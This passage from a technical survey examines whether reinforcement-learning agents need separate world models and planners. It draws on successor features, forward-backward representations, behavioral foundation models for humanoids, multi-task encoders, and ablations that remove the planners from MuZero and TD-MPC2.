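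Alex Flint's algorithm, which adjusts a plan against many sampled models of the world, shows why the internal parts are hard to identify. It imitates an agent that first fits a world model and then searches for a plan, but it combines the two steps in a single loop. Flint assumes that both steps are some kind of gradient descent. Someone who had only the loop's machine code might struggle to tell which instructions do the modeling and which do the planning. Flint concludes that the best agents need not have separate parts for the two, because every agent with separate parts has an equally good counterpart without them.

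The construction is weaker evidence against search than against a stored world model. The loop still improves a plan by predicting what the plan would achieve, so it is a planner in the sense used here. It lacks a lasting world model that other tasks could use. For a second goal, it would have to sample and score models again, whereas an agent that had stored its conclusions could go straight to planning. An agent with many goals in one environment therefore has a practical reason to keep a separate model, even though its behavior doesn't require one.

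Another example from the same discussion suggests that limits on time can have this effect. A central computer sends out simple robots each day, keeps the ones that collect the most of some resource, and builds more like them. This process improves slowly, and it is hard to point to a world model or planner in it. Engineers could speed it up by using video from the robots to train a predictor of how well a given policy will do, then searching for policies predicted to do well. The system would then have a clear world model and a clear planner, both added to make progress faster.

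In the discussion, Wentworth said that a single system that steers the world without a model or planning could in principle disprove the conjecture. But a counterexample might only show that the problem statement had left out a condition, since some counterexamples might work only in very specific circumstances. To disprove the conjecture, Wentworth said, someone would have to show that nothing basically like it is true. Flint's loop generally needs more computation than the agent it imitates, so it leaves open a version of the conjecture that limits computation.

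## Successor features: shared predictions without search

A floor plan records where each single move leads. To judge a route, a planner has to chain many of these facts together, and it has to do this again for every new destination. A policy can avoid this work by storing long-run predictions. These predictions are a world model in the sense used here, and many tasks can share them with very little computation at decision time.

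### Counting future visits

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which describes a state by the states that follow it under a fixed policy. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall are neighbors on a map but can have very different futures, so a learner shouldn't treat them as similar. For a policy π, the entry for state s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted:

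$$M^\pi(s, a, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{1}\{s_{t+1} = s'\} \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a,\, \pi\right]$$

The term 1{…} equals one when the robot enters s′ and zero otherwise. Suppose the office robot patrols a fixed route that enters the kitchen once, on the third move, and the library once, on the sixth. With γ = 0.9, the entry for the kitchen is 0.9², or 0.81, and the entry for the library is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If entering the kitchen earns 10 points, the patrol is worth 8.1. If the 10 points move to the library, it is worth 5.9, and the robot can work this out without driving the route again. The same multiplication works for any reward r that depends on the state entered:

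$$Q_r^\pi(s, a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s, a, s') \, r(s')$$

Here Q is the value of taking action a and then following π. Anyone who knows the policy can also recover the one-step model's transition probabilities from an exact and complete table of visits by solving linear equations.

### From visits to features

A table with a column for every state is impractical in a large environment. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the states with a short list of features φ, such as the number of apples and pears a robot picks on a move. They assume that the reward for a move is a weighted sum of its features, φ · w, where the weights w define the task. The value of a policy then splits into two parts:

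$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \phi_{t+1} \cdot w\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \phi_{t+1}\right] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

The weights w don't change along the route, so we can move them outside the expectation. The remaining expectation, ψ, is the vector of successor features, which are the predicted discounted totals of each feature under π. It depends on the environment and the policy but not on the task, so changing the task changes only w.

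Ordinary reinforcement learning can estimate ψ by treating each feature as a reward. However, the predictions carry over only to rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. For example, no weights w can express a bonus for finishing with equal numbers of apples and pears.

### Choosing among stored policies

Successor features can evaluate an old policy on a new task, but the system still needs a new policy. Barreto and colleagues obtain one through generalized policy improvement (GPI). If the system has stored policies π₁ to πₙ along with their successor features, it chooses

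$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(s, a) \cdot w$$

For each action, this rule finds the stored policy that would do best after it, and then it takes the action with the highest value. It repeats the comparison at the next state, so the robot may follow different stored policies at different points along its route. If every estimated value is within ε of the truth, the new policy satisfies

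$$Q^\pi(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With exact predictions, it is therefore at least as good as the best stored policy from every state. It can be better than all of them if different policies are best in different places.

Suppose a fruit-picking robot learned one policy when only apples earned a reward and another when only pears did. If we ignore discounting, the apple policy collects 4 apples and 1 pear from the starting point, and the pear policy collects 1 apple and 3 pears. Their successor features are (4, 1) and (1, 3), which give these values for three new tasks:

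| New task | Weights | Apple policy | Pear policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fruits worth 1 | (1, 1) | 5 | 4 |
| Pears worth twice as much | (1, 2) | 6 | 7 |
| Each pear costs 1 | (1, −1) | 3 | −2 |

The robot can pick the better policy for each task with a few multiplications, without trying out the policies or simulating where they lead.

Now suppose that a gate two moves north of the start opens onto a route with 4 apples and 3 pears. Neither policy takes this route. Both are still optimal for their own tasks, because the extra pears were worthless when the robot learned the apple policy, and the extra apples were worthless when it learned the pear policy. When each piece of fruit is worth 1, the route is worth 7, but GPI misses it. After one move north, both policies would turn back, so the predictions for that move are still (4, 1) and (1, 3). A planner with a one-step model would also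 consider a second move north and find the route.

Barreto and colleagues also limit how far GPI can fall short of the best possible policy for a new task:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

Here w_j are the weights of the tasks for which the system has stored optimal policies, and φ_max is the largest length of the feature vector for one move. The weights (1, 1) are a distance of 1 from both (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the robot picks at most one piece of fruit per move and γ is 0.9, the bound on the loss is 20. No route could be worth more than 10, so the bound guarantees nothing for this task. If pears were worth only 0.1, the bound would be 2, so it is informative mainly when the new task is close to an old one.

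GPI can work well on varied tasks. Barreto and colleagues gave an agent a sequence of 250 navigation tasks in a four-room building, where the rewards for three classes of object changed from task to task. The agent earned more than twice the average return of a method that reused old policies without successor features. That method earned about twice as much as standard Q-learning. But the agent stored a new set of predictions every time the task changed, so its storage grew with the number of tasks.

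### One pair of networks for every reward

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, remove both the list of stored policies and the hand-chosen features. Their forward-backward representation consists of two functions that each output d numbers. The forward function F(s, a, z) summarizes the future after an action, and the backward function B(s′) summarizes the ways to reach a state. The vector z selects a policy from a continuous family. Training adjusts F and B so that, for every z,

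$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s')\,\rho(s'), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z) \cdot z$$

where ρ(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the training data. When someone specifies a reward r, the system averages B over the training states, weighted by their rewards:

$$z_r = \sum_{s'} \rho(s')\, r(s')\, B(s')$$

It then follows the policy for z_r, which is optimal when the approximation is exact. Multiplying the first equation by r(s′) and summing over all states gives the value of π_z for reward r on the left side and F(s, a, z) · z_r on the right. When z = z_r, the policy picks the action that maximizes this quantity. It therefore always takes the best action according to its own value function, so by a standard result no other policy is better.

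All the optimization takes place in training, where F has to work for every z at once. After that, the system only has to compute an average to find z for a new task. It sets z to B(g) to send an agent to a state g, and subtracts a multiple of another state's B to make the agent avoid that state on the way. Adding the vectors for two goals sends the agent to the nearer one. The vector z therefore represents the agent's objective. Touati and Ollivier demonstrated these combinations in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

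Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that the exact version requires d to be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is 400 for the small maze and infinite for a robot with continuous movements. With any smaller d, the predicted values can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards.

Useful rewards may be easier to handle. Touati and Ollivier argue that 2n dimensions are enough for navigation on an n-dimensional grid. About 100 were enough for Ms. Pac-Man with screen images as input. When d is too small, the system blurs nearby states together. In a grid maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal.

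### Behavioral foundation models

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes a behavioral foundation model as an agent that trains without rewards in one environment and can then produce good policies for a broad family of rewards with no extra learning or planning. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) was an early systematic test of it on 13 simulated control tasks. With good training data, forward-backward representations reached 85 percent of the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the rewards. Successor features did nearly as well with one choice of features but gave inconsistent results with most others.

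Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, applied the method to a simulated human body. Their model, Meta Motivo, learned a forward-backward representation while an extra training term pushed its movements toward those in 29 hours of motion-capture recordings. They tested it without further training on 45 reward functions, 50 target poses and 990 new motions to imitate. For comparison, they trained separate policies for individual tasks and ran a planner that tried out action sequences in the simulator itself.

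| Test | Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters | Task-specific training | Planner using the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on 45 rewards | 152 | 180 | 250 | 179 |
| Success on 50 poses | 48% | 66% | 98% | 73% |
| Success on 990 new motions | 83% | 84% | 94% | not tested |

On the reward tasks, the smaller model reached 61 percent of the task-specific policies' score and the larger one 72 percent. Part of this gap may come from rewards that don't fully describe the intended behavior. When 50 people compared video clips, they judged the smaller model and the task-specific policies about equally successful on these tasks, and they found the model's movements more human-like 83 percent of the time. The gap on poses is harder to discount in this way.

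The planner's scores show what search could add if computation time didn't matter. It beat the smaller model by about 18 percent on rewards, but it took at least 30 minutes to produce ten seconds of movement. Meta Motivo took 12 seconds, ten of them to turn the reward into a vector z. The planner also had perfect predictions because it used the simulator. With a learned model instead, it performed poorly on every kind of task.

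*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo et al., 2025) brought the approach to a physical humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. Without retraining, a single model imitated dances, moved into target poses and followed rewards for walking speed or arm height. The robot also recovered when people kicked it or dragged it to the ground.

The robot did less well when its body changed. With a four-kilogram weight on its torso, it lost its balance on one leg within five seconds. Li and colleagues then tested many values of z in a simulator and selected the best ones. With the improved z and the same network weights, the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. In this case, search outside the policy found a behavior that the policy could already perform but that the usual formula for z had not produced.

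These models share predictions only about what they observe. Meta Motivo observes only its own body, so it cannot navigate around obstacles or handle objects. It also performs poorly on ground movements, which are far from its motion-capture data. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out a similar limit in the BFM-Zero controller, whose backward function receives only the robot's own state, so z cannot encode a reward that depends on a door or a cube. A single z is also one command for the whole task, which suits "raise your arms" better than a sequence of steps. *P-BFM* (2026) adds perception to the part of the network that chooses actions, so the same z works on different terrains.

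### Whether the final comparison is search

GPI compares candidate actions by their predicted results, so by the definition used here it is a planner with a depth of one. Barreto and colleagues write that it corresponds "in some sense to planning at a higher level", because each prediction covers a whole course of behavior. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* instead calls GPI model-free, a label for methods that don't plan with a model of the environment. Both use different names for the same computation, which is one round of comparison over stored predictions.

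The humanoid models don't make even this comparison, because a robot with continuous movements has infinitely many possible actions. Instead, training produces a separate network that takes the state and z and directly outputs an action with a high predicted value. The forward function is used only to train this network, so the finished controller is an amortized policy with a represented objective.

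A successor-feature agent arguably meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, because it has an explicit objective and picks the action that scores highest on it. For the argument about risk, though, whether it meets the definition matters less than what it can do in unfamiliar circumstances. Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent could pursue the wrong object even in a maze it had never seen. A successor-feature agent's predictions come from the environment where it trained, so they would be wrong in a new maze unless the network had learned to predict the effects of a new layout.

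Multi-step search can still improve on these predictions. *Reinforcement Learning* describes an extension of GPI that outperforms the stored policies by adding a world model and searching further ahead. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) trains a model to predict where each of many existing policies will lead over different lengths of time, then plans sequences of those policies. Planning this way consistently beat both the individual policies and planning over single actions, with the largest gains on long tasks. Such a planner might find the fruit robot's gate if one of its policies led through it.

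### Speed and ease of learning

A complete successor representation of the small maze has 40,000 entries per policy, or 320,000 bits at eight bits each, while the maze's map takes 180 bits. Tracking only apples and pears reduces the representation to 6,400 bits per policy, which is still far larger than the map, so compression alone would favor the map.

Successor features are also harder to correct than a floor plan. If builders close a corridor, every prediction and stored policy that uses it becomes wrong. Changing w or z doesn't help, because the error is in the predictions.

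The clearest advantage of successor features is speed. With two policies, four actions and two features, GPI needs 16 multiplications per decision in a maze of any size, compared with about four million operations for a full search of the large maze. Over 1,000 decisions in the large maze, counting one bit per operation would add about four billion bits to the planner's total, far more than the stored predictions take up. The same difference appears in a real control problem, the humanoid, which must choose 30 actions a second. The planner needed about six seconds for each action.

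Long-run predictions may also be more reliable than chains of one-step predictions. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) compares two networks with the same architecture, one trained to predict the next state and the other to predict states much further ahead. The one-step network was more accurate about the immediate future, but its errors accumulated when it was applied repeatedly, while the long-run network stayed accurate far into the future. Such accumulated errors may help explain why planning with a learned model went so badly for the simulated humanoid.

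Touati and Ollivier go further and call their representation "simpler to learn than a model of the world", but the evidence for this is weaker. A forward-backward representation has to learn predictions about a family of policies while those predictions are changing the policies. Zheng and colleagues show that the standard proof of convergence fails for this reason, though the method might still converge. In an environment with three states and three actions, the method had not reached a correct solution after 100,000 training steps.

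A later, simplified version of the method predicts the results of only one policy, the one that generated the training data, and uses those predictions to choose better actions. It converged in the small environment and scored 24 percent higher on average across ten benchmark domains. It can fall short when a good policy is many improvements away from the original one.

One-step prediction can also help a system learn the features. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) trains a network to predict the next state in compressed form, with a penalty that stops different states from collapsing into the same description. The resulting features were competitive with those from more complex long-run methods. The system still learns successor features on top of them, because with one-step predictions alone it would need a planner to choose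 its actions.

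## Multi-task agents with shared encoders, with and without a planner

Successor features depend on a description of the state that suits many tasks. In most multi-task agents, a network learns such a description from all the tasks at once. Some of these agents also have a planner, and researchers have measured how removing it changes their scores.

### One encoder and many heads

The standard design has a shared encoder φ, which turns an observation into a list of numbers called features, and a small network for each task, called a head. A robot arm's encoder might turn joint angles and object positions into 512 features. One head would then turn these features into movements that open a drawer, and another into movements that press a button. Training minimizes the average loss over T tasks:

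$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t\big(h_t(\phi(s))\big)$$

Only data from task t changes the head h_t. The encoder's gradient is the sum of the gradients from all tasks, so training on the drawer task also changes the features that the button head receives.

Many recent agents replace the separate heads with one network that receives the task as an input. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025) trains such a network on 10 or 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. A task code is added to every observation, and each update uses the same amount of data from every task.

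### Dividing the cost of the encoder

A shared encoder lets tasks pool their data. Suppose each observation contains 1,000 numbers, and the right output for every task depends on the same ten weighted sums of them. A linear rule for a single task has 1,000 weights to estimate. A shared linear encoder has 10,000 weights, and each task's head adds only ten. For 100 tasks, separate rules have 100,000 weights in total and the shared design has 11,000, or 110 per task. With ten tasks or fewer, the separate rules have fewer weights.

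Theorems about this design bound the average error, beyond that of the best possible encoder and heads, by roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_\phi}{nT}} + \sqrt{\frac{C_h}{n}}$$

In this bound, n is the number of examples per task, and C_φ and C_h measure how flexible the encoder and each head are. The encoder trains on all nT examples, while each head trains only on the n examples from its own task. Adding tasks therefore shrinks the encoder's term toward zero but leaves the head's term unchanged.

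*The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) establishes when a shared representation beats learning each task independently. For linear binary classifiers, it shows how this depends on the number of examples, the number of tasks and the dimension of the data. *Sharing Knowledge in Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (D'Eramo, Tateo and colleagues, 2020) extends this kind of analysis to reinforcement learning, where an agent improves its value estimates over many rounds and errors carry over from one round to the next.

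The bound has the same form as the accounts for the mazes, with one term divided among the tasks and another that each task adds. But it does not depend on what the encoder computes, so it would favor sharing a floor plan, an edge detector or the early stages of a search, as long as every task could use it.

### When tasks interfere

Sharing can also lower performance, because a change that helps one task may harm another. Suppose an encoder has two weights. The change that would most improve the drawer task points in the direction (4, 0), and for the button task it points in the direction (−1, 1). A small step in the direction of their sum, (3, 1), helps the drawer task but harms the button task, because the dot product of (3, 1) and (−1, 1) is −2.

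Gradient surgery, a method from 2020, removes the part of each direction that opposes the other. It turns (4, 0) into (2, 2) and (−1, 1) into (0, 1). The new sum, (2, 3), improves both tasks, although the drawer task improves less than before.

Some interference between tasks comes only from differences in the scale of their rewards. A task that gives thousands of points produces much larger gradients than one that gives a single point. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), early work found such differences to be a major difficulty, so the designers of Meta-World, a benchmark with 50 tasks for a simulated arm, rewrote its rewards on more similar scales. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) instead trains its agent to predict which of 101 ranges on a logarithmic scale a reward falls into, so the size of the loss no longer depends on the size of the rewards.

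Tasks can also share less of an agent's network. *Attentive Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bräm, Brunner and colleagues, 2019) trained an attention network that assigns tasks to sub-networks separately for each state, so tasks can share a sub-network where this helps and use different ones where they interfere. The method did at least as well as two existing approaches with fewer parameters.

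The bit counts for the mazes don't include interference between tasks, because every task could use the same map without any loss. In a trained network, tasks can interfere with each other, so sharing a component can be a bad choice even when it saves parameters.

### From 80 tasks to 200

TD-MPC2 shares almost everything. One set of networks handles 80 simulated control tasks, with bodies that range from a pendulum to a robot arm. Each task has its own embedding, a list of 96 learned numbers that all the networks receive as an input. The version with about five million parameters divides them as follows:

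| Part | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Encoder | 167,936 |
| Dynamics (predicts the next features) | 843,264 |
| Reward predictor | 631,397 |
| Policy | 582,668 |
| Five value functions | 3,156,985 |
| Embeddings for 80 tasks | 7,680 |

The embeddings make up 0.14 percent of the total. The planner isn't in the table because it is code with no learned parameters. These proportions resemble those of the large maze, where the map took up nearly all the bits.

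However, Hansen and colleagues chose these proportions when they wrote the planner by hand and gave all tasks the same networks. Although the agent's scores can show how useful such parts are when tasks share them, they can't show whether pressure toward short descriptions would produce the same parts in a network that could develop others.

The embeddings are better evidence of what training favors, because their values are learned. Hansen and colleagues found that distances between embeddings follow the tasks' dynamics, such as the body and the objects involved, more closely than their objectives, such as walking or running. This fits the idea that tasks mainly share knowledge of how things move. But the dynamics network also receives the embedding, and it needs some information about which body it is controlling to predict movements well.

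The average score over the 80 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose with model size, from 16.0 at one million parameters to 49.5 at five million and 70.6 at 317 million. At a given size, agents with only 15 tasks scored higher than agents with 80, as we would expect if tasks compete for capacity.

*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents like these need their planners. It cites Nauman and colleagues (2025), who achieved large multi-task gains mainly by enlarging the value function. Its experiments compare Newt, the successor to TD-MPC2, with MR.Q, which learns to predict but never plans.

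On a combined set of 200 tasks, MR.Q learned faster than Newt. After two million steps, its average score was 0.11, against 0.08 for Newt, though the two finished at similar levels. On 28 new tasks, MR.Q scored 0.13 and Newt scored 0.09 before any further training. After 200,000 training steps on each task, MR.Q scored 0.62 and Newt scored 0.55.

A multi-task agent can therefore be strong without a planner, at least on these tasks. But the comparison doesn't show what a planner contributes, because MR.Q and Newt differ in other ways. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also tested TD3, an agent with no planner, encoder or prediction losses. It matched or beat Newt in all four groups of tasks where they compared the two, so better features can't fully explain Newt's disadvantage.

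### Whether the shared features contain dynamics

An encoder trained only on rewards has no direct reason to represent how the world changes. An auxiliary prediction loss gives it one. During training, MR.Q takes the features z of the current state and an action a, and predicts the next features z′, the reward r and whether the episode ends. Leaving out the weights on each term, the additional loss is

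$$\lVert \hat{z}' - z' \rVert^2 + \ell(\hat{r}, r) + \ell(\hat{d}, d)$$

where hats mark predictions, d records whether the episode ended, and ℓ measures the error of a prediction. The gradients pass back through the encoder, so the features have to carry information that helps with these predictions. After training, someone could delete the layers that output the predictions without changing any of the agent's actions. Like the patrol robot with its camera predictions, MR.Q has a world model and no planner.

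The clearest evidence that such prediction losses help comes from single tasks. Obando-Ceron and colleagues added them to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in tasks with a simulated cheetah and humanoid. Without the losses, PPO improved little or not at all as its network grew. Adding them improved its performance at all four network sizes.

Their multi-task evidence is harder to interpret. Capturing 95 percent of the variation in MR.Q's features took 89 independent directions in one group of tasks and 66 in another, compared with 21 and 15 for TD3. But TD3 lacks both MR.Q's encoder and its prediction losses, so either could explain the difference. Plots of MR.Q's features also show a separate cluster for each task. This is weak evidence that the features capture dynamics, because the encoder receives the task as an input and could form such clusters without predicting anything.

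A probe would test the features more directly. Researchers freeze the encoder and train a small network to use its features and an action to predict a quantity such as the speed of a joint two moves later. They then do the same with an untrained encoder and with one trained only to recognize images. If the multi-task encoder's features allow better predictions than both, the encoder has probably learned something about dynamics beyond useful visual features. But the probe doesn't show that the policy uses this information.

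The probe should predict a physical quantity rather than the network's own next features. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that MR.Q and TD-MPC2 both predict their own features with very small errors. An encoder could achieve such small errors by leaving out whatever is hard to predict.

In tests with camera images, Obando-Ceron and colleagues gave both MR.Q and Newt the same frozen, pretrained image encoder, DINOv2. MR.Q still learned faster and reached higher final scores in all five groups of tasks. Since the visual features were the same, the difference must have arisen in the layers above the encoder.

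### Removing the planner from MuZero

Researchers need to compare versions of the same agent to find out what a planner contributes. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, suits this comparison because it uses search in three separate places. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as able to plan without knowing the rules of its environment, by learning an abstract model and searching with it.

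MuZero's encoder turns past observations into a hidden state. A dynamics network predicts the reward and next hidden state for any action, and another network proposes actions and estimates values. A tree search uses all three to choose an action. The network that proposes actions learns to imitate the search's results, which moves some of the search's computation into an amortized policy.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained versions of MuZero separately on each of eight tasks: Go on a small board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, three arcade-style games and controlling three simulated bodies. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

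| Where the agent searches more than one step ahead | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7 |
| Computing what the policy should imitate | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these and choosing actions in tests | 100 |

Search helped mostly during training. An agent that trained with search but acted without it kept about 90% of the full score. Search at test time helped a lot only in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright.

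Searching two steps ahead during training was also enough for reasonable performance, even in Sokoban and Go. In most of the other tasks, search depth made little difference.

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether planning helps more in unfamiliar surroundings by training agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and then giving them new mazes. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly, and too much search lowered the score. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes. A better model wasn't enough, because the search also relied on a policy and value estimates that the agents had learned in the old mazes.

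The same weakness appeared when Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn. Performance collapsed even with the perfect simulator. Breadth-first search evaluated actions that the policy would rarely take, and the value estimates for those actions were unreliable.

### Adding and removing a planner in robot control

TD-MPC2's planner works with continuous movements, so it can't list every action. It samples 512 sequences of three moves, some of them from the policy. For each one, it adds the predicted rewards to a value estimate for the state after the last move:

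$$\sum_{t=0}^{2} \gamma^t \hat{r}_t + \gamma^3 Q(\hat{z}_3, \pi(\hat{z}_3))$$

The planner keeps the best 64 action sequences, samples new ones near them, and usually repeats this six times before the agent makes one move. Each decision takes about 9,200 predicted steps, but the planner predicts only three moves ahead and relies on a value function learned in training to estimate what follows.

Chang and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 and MR.Q with and without this planner, using a separate agent for each task. On 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which are scored out of 1,000, the planner raised TD-MPC2's score on 11 and by 91 points on average. It lowered MR.Q's score on all 12, by 221 points on average. In Gym, an older set of five tasks, the planner improved each agent's score on only one task. The planner chose actions both while the agents gathered training data and during testing,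 so these results combine its effect on training with its effect on action choice in the tests.

The two agents' models predicted about equally well, so model accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Chang and colleagues attribute it to the value functions. An agent's value function is trained to estimate the value of the actions its policy would take. If the planner chooses the actions during training, the data may contain few examples of what the policy would have done, and some value estimates become much too high. The planner then tends to choose action sequences that lead to these overestimates.

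Their remedy was an agent called MRS.Q, which adds the planner to MR.Q and uses the lowest of ten value estimates. Averages over more than 50 tasks show how much this matters:

| Benchmark | MR.Q, no planner | MR.Q with planner | MRS.Q, with planner | TD-MPC2, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 | 0.41 |
| DeepMind Control | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| HumanoidBench, no hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
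| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

With this change, planning seems to help a lot on the humanoid tasks and very little on the others. MRS.Q also differs from MR.Q in its value functions and a few settings, so the planner may not account for all of the improvement. The planner also makes training much slower. On one task, training took 10 hours for MR.Q, 16 hours for MR.Q with ten value functions, and 53 hours for MRS.Q.

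A planner that samples at random can fail even with a perfect model. In an example from the same paper, only one of ten actions at each step avoids a dead end. A thousand random sequences of three moves have a 63 percent chance of including the right one. With a thousand sequences of ten moves, the chance is one in ten million. An agent with exact values would only need to compare the ten possible next moves.

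Planning at decision time has clearer benefits in some manipulation tasks. *Slot-MPC* (2026) uses a world model that represents a scene as separate objects. Its planner improves a sequence of actions by following gradients through the model. On the more complex tasks, the agent did notably better with this planner than with its policy alone. A sampling planner similar to TD-MPC2's performed significantly worse, so the result of an ablation can depend heavily on the choice of planner.

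Dreamer, by contrast, chooses actions with an amortized policy and no planner. It trains the policy on experience imagined by its world model, and uses that imagined experience only during training. Hansen and colleagues compared TD-MPC2 with DreamerV3 on 104 tasks, training on one task at a time, and TD-MPC2 scored higher in all four groups of tasks. They note that DreamerV3 had achieved strong results in Atari games and Minecraft, which have discrete actions that TD-MPC2 can't yet handle. The two agents also differ in size, training losses and amount of training per step, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

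Training on imagined experience has its own problems. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, studied related methods that add a model's predictions to the training data. These methods worked well in Gym, but their performance could drop sharply in the DeepMind Control Suite.

A shared world model can support a separate amortized policy for each task. *PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2025) first trains one world model on recorded data from many tasks, then uses gradients through the model to train a policy for each task in less than ten minutes. Without planning at decision time, it earned up to 27 percent more reward than existing methods on a set of 80 tasks.

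### Models that predict only value

MuZero's dynamics network learns only from rewards, values and policies. It never has to predict what the agent will see. Hamrick and colleagues describe its model as value equivalent, which means that it gives the same values as the real environment even if it is wrong about other things. In a simplified form, a model with transitions p̂ and rewards r̂ is value equivalent for a value function v if, for every state and action,

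$$\hat{r}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{p}(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Suppose driving east takes the office robot to the kitchen half the time and to the library the other half. For its current task, the kitchen is worth 10 and the library is worth 0. A model might predict that the robot always arrives in the copy room, which is worth 5. This prediction gives the right average value, so a planner that uses the model will choose well, even though the robot never reaches the copy room.

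Predicting observations accurately seems to add little to MuZero's play. When Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero to reconstruct its observations, the model became slightly more accurate, but the agent's behavior didn't change in any important way. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) varied the weight on a similar loss in Go and in the video game Breakout and found no clear trend in playing strength.

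Training only for value can also go wrong. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) constructs examples of random environments in which MuZero's loss fails. It also constructs examples in which the loss needs exponentially many samples, even though the environment is deterministic and the data cover it well.

For a single task, a value-equivalent model can be much shorter than a full description of the dynamics, so compression might favor it. Sharing it with other tasks removes some of this advantage. If a new task makes the kitchen worth 2, the library 6 and the copy room 9, driving east is worth 4 on average, but the model predicts 9.

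Each additional task restricts what the model can predict. In a building with 100 rooms, if the rewards are known, one value function gives one equation for the 100 probabilities of where a move leads. With 100 value functions, none of them a weighted sum of the others, only the true probabilities satisfy all the equations. A model shared by many varied tasks would then have to predict where each move leads, even if it were trained only to get the values right.

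## Goal-conditioned policies: a represented objective without search

A goal-conditioned policy receives its goal as an input, so one network can be used for many goals. Many of these policies produce each action in a single pass through the network, with no built-in planner. Such policies represent an objective but have no obvious search, so they are a good test of whether a system can be dangerous without internal search.

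### A value for every state and goal

A universal value function V(s, g) takes both a state and a goal as inputs, so one function covers every goal. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, train such functions in two steps. The known values can be arranged in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. The first step finds an embedding (a short list of numbers) for each state and each goal, such that combining a state's embedding with a goal's approximately reproduces their table entry. The second step trains networks to compute these embeddings from the states and goals.

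The table for the small maze has 10,000 entries. If embeddings of ten numbers were enough, the 100 states and 100 goals would need only 2,000 numbers. The networks can also compute embeddings for goals that never appeared in training, and Schaul and colleagues showed that the resulting values can generalize to these goals. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Universal Successor Features Approximators* that this generalization depends on interpolation. It should therefore work best for goals that resemble familiar ones.

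An untrained agent rarely reaches the goal it receives, so it gets little feedback. Hindsight relabeling avoids this problem by changing the goal after the fact. If the robot sets out for the library and ends up in the kitchen, the training program stores the trip as an example of how to reach the kitchen. Any state the robot passed through can serve as the new goal. A trip of 50 moves passes through 51 states, which gives 1,275 pairs of an earlier state and a later one that can serve as its goal.

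### Learning which actions lead where

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, turn this relabeling into a complete learning method. One network computes an embedding φ(s, a) of a state and action, and another computes an embedding ψ(g) of a goal. For each state and action in the agent's records, training picks one state that the agent reached later on the same trip and one from a random trip. It then adjusts both networks to raise the dot product for the first and lower it for the second. With ideal training, the dot product becomes

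$$\phi(s,a) \cdot \psi(g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s, a)}{p(g)}$$

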